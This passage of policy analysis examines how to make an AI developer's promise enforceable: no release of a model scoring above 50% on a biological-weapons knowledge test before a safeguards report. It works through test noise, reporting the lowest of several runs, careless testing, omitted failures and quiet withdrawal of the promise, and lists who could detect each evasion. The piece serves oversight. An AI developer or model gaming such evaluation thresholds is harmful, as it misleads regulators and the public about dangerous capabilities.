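*No model that scores above 50% on a named test of biological-weapons knowledge will be available to customers before we publish a test of that model's safeguards.*

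Anyone can now say what would break the promise. Some loopholes remain, such as whether a preview for ten favoured customers counts as making the model available. The 50% threshold is also less precise than it looks. If a model's true ability is 52% and each run of the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run will come out below 50% about a quarter of the time. A company that runs the test three times and reports the lowest score gets below the threshold with a probability of

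1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

The company should therefore promise to do a specific number of runs and use the average. The table shows who could detect different ways of breaking or getting around that promise.

| What the company does | Who could notice | What the law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model in March and publishes the safeguards test in April | Anyone who compares the dates | California could fine it if the promise was in its safety framework; the FTC could act if the promise mattered to customers |
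| Tests the model carelessly, reports 45% and says the promise doesn't apply | An embedded evaluator or an employee; perhaps outside testers after release | The same, if the reported score was misleading |
| Publishes the safeguards test but leaves out the failures | An embedded evaluator or an employee | The same |
| Uses the model internally for six months without testing its safeguards | An embedded evaluator or an employee | Nothing under this promise, which covers only customers; California requires separate summaries of internal risks |

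Late publication is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check the dates without access to the company. It is probably also the least likely, since the company would know that everyone could see it. A careless test is more tempting. If an outsider later gets 60% from the same model, that is good evidence that something went wrong, much as road tests gave investigators a reason to question Volkswagen. But the company may reply that the outsider used better tools, and only someone who saw the original test can tell whether the company tried properly.

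Even an embedded evaluator may not be able to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but did not find that they had. If a company and its evaluator reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a court is unlikely to call the company's statement deceptive. A numerical threshold with a fixed procedure leaves less room for disagreement than a description such as "substantially accelerates research", although the number may measure the danger less well.

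The company could also avoid a breach by withdrawing the promise. Under SB 53 it would have up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the promise and release the model on the same day. The promise could include a notice period to prevent this, so that any change takes effect only 90 days after the company announces it. Customers, employees and regulators would then have time to object before the model came out.
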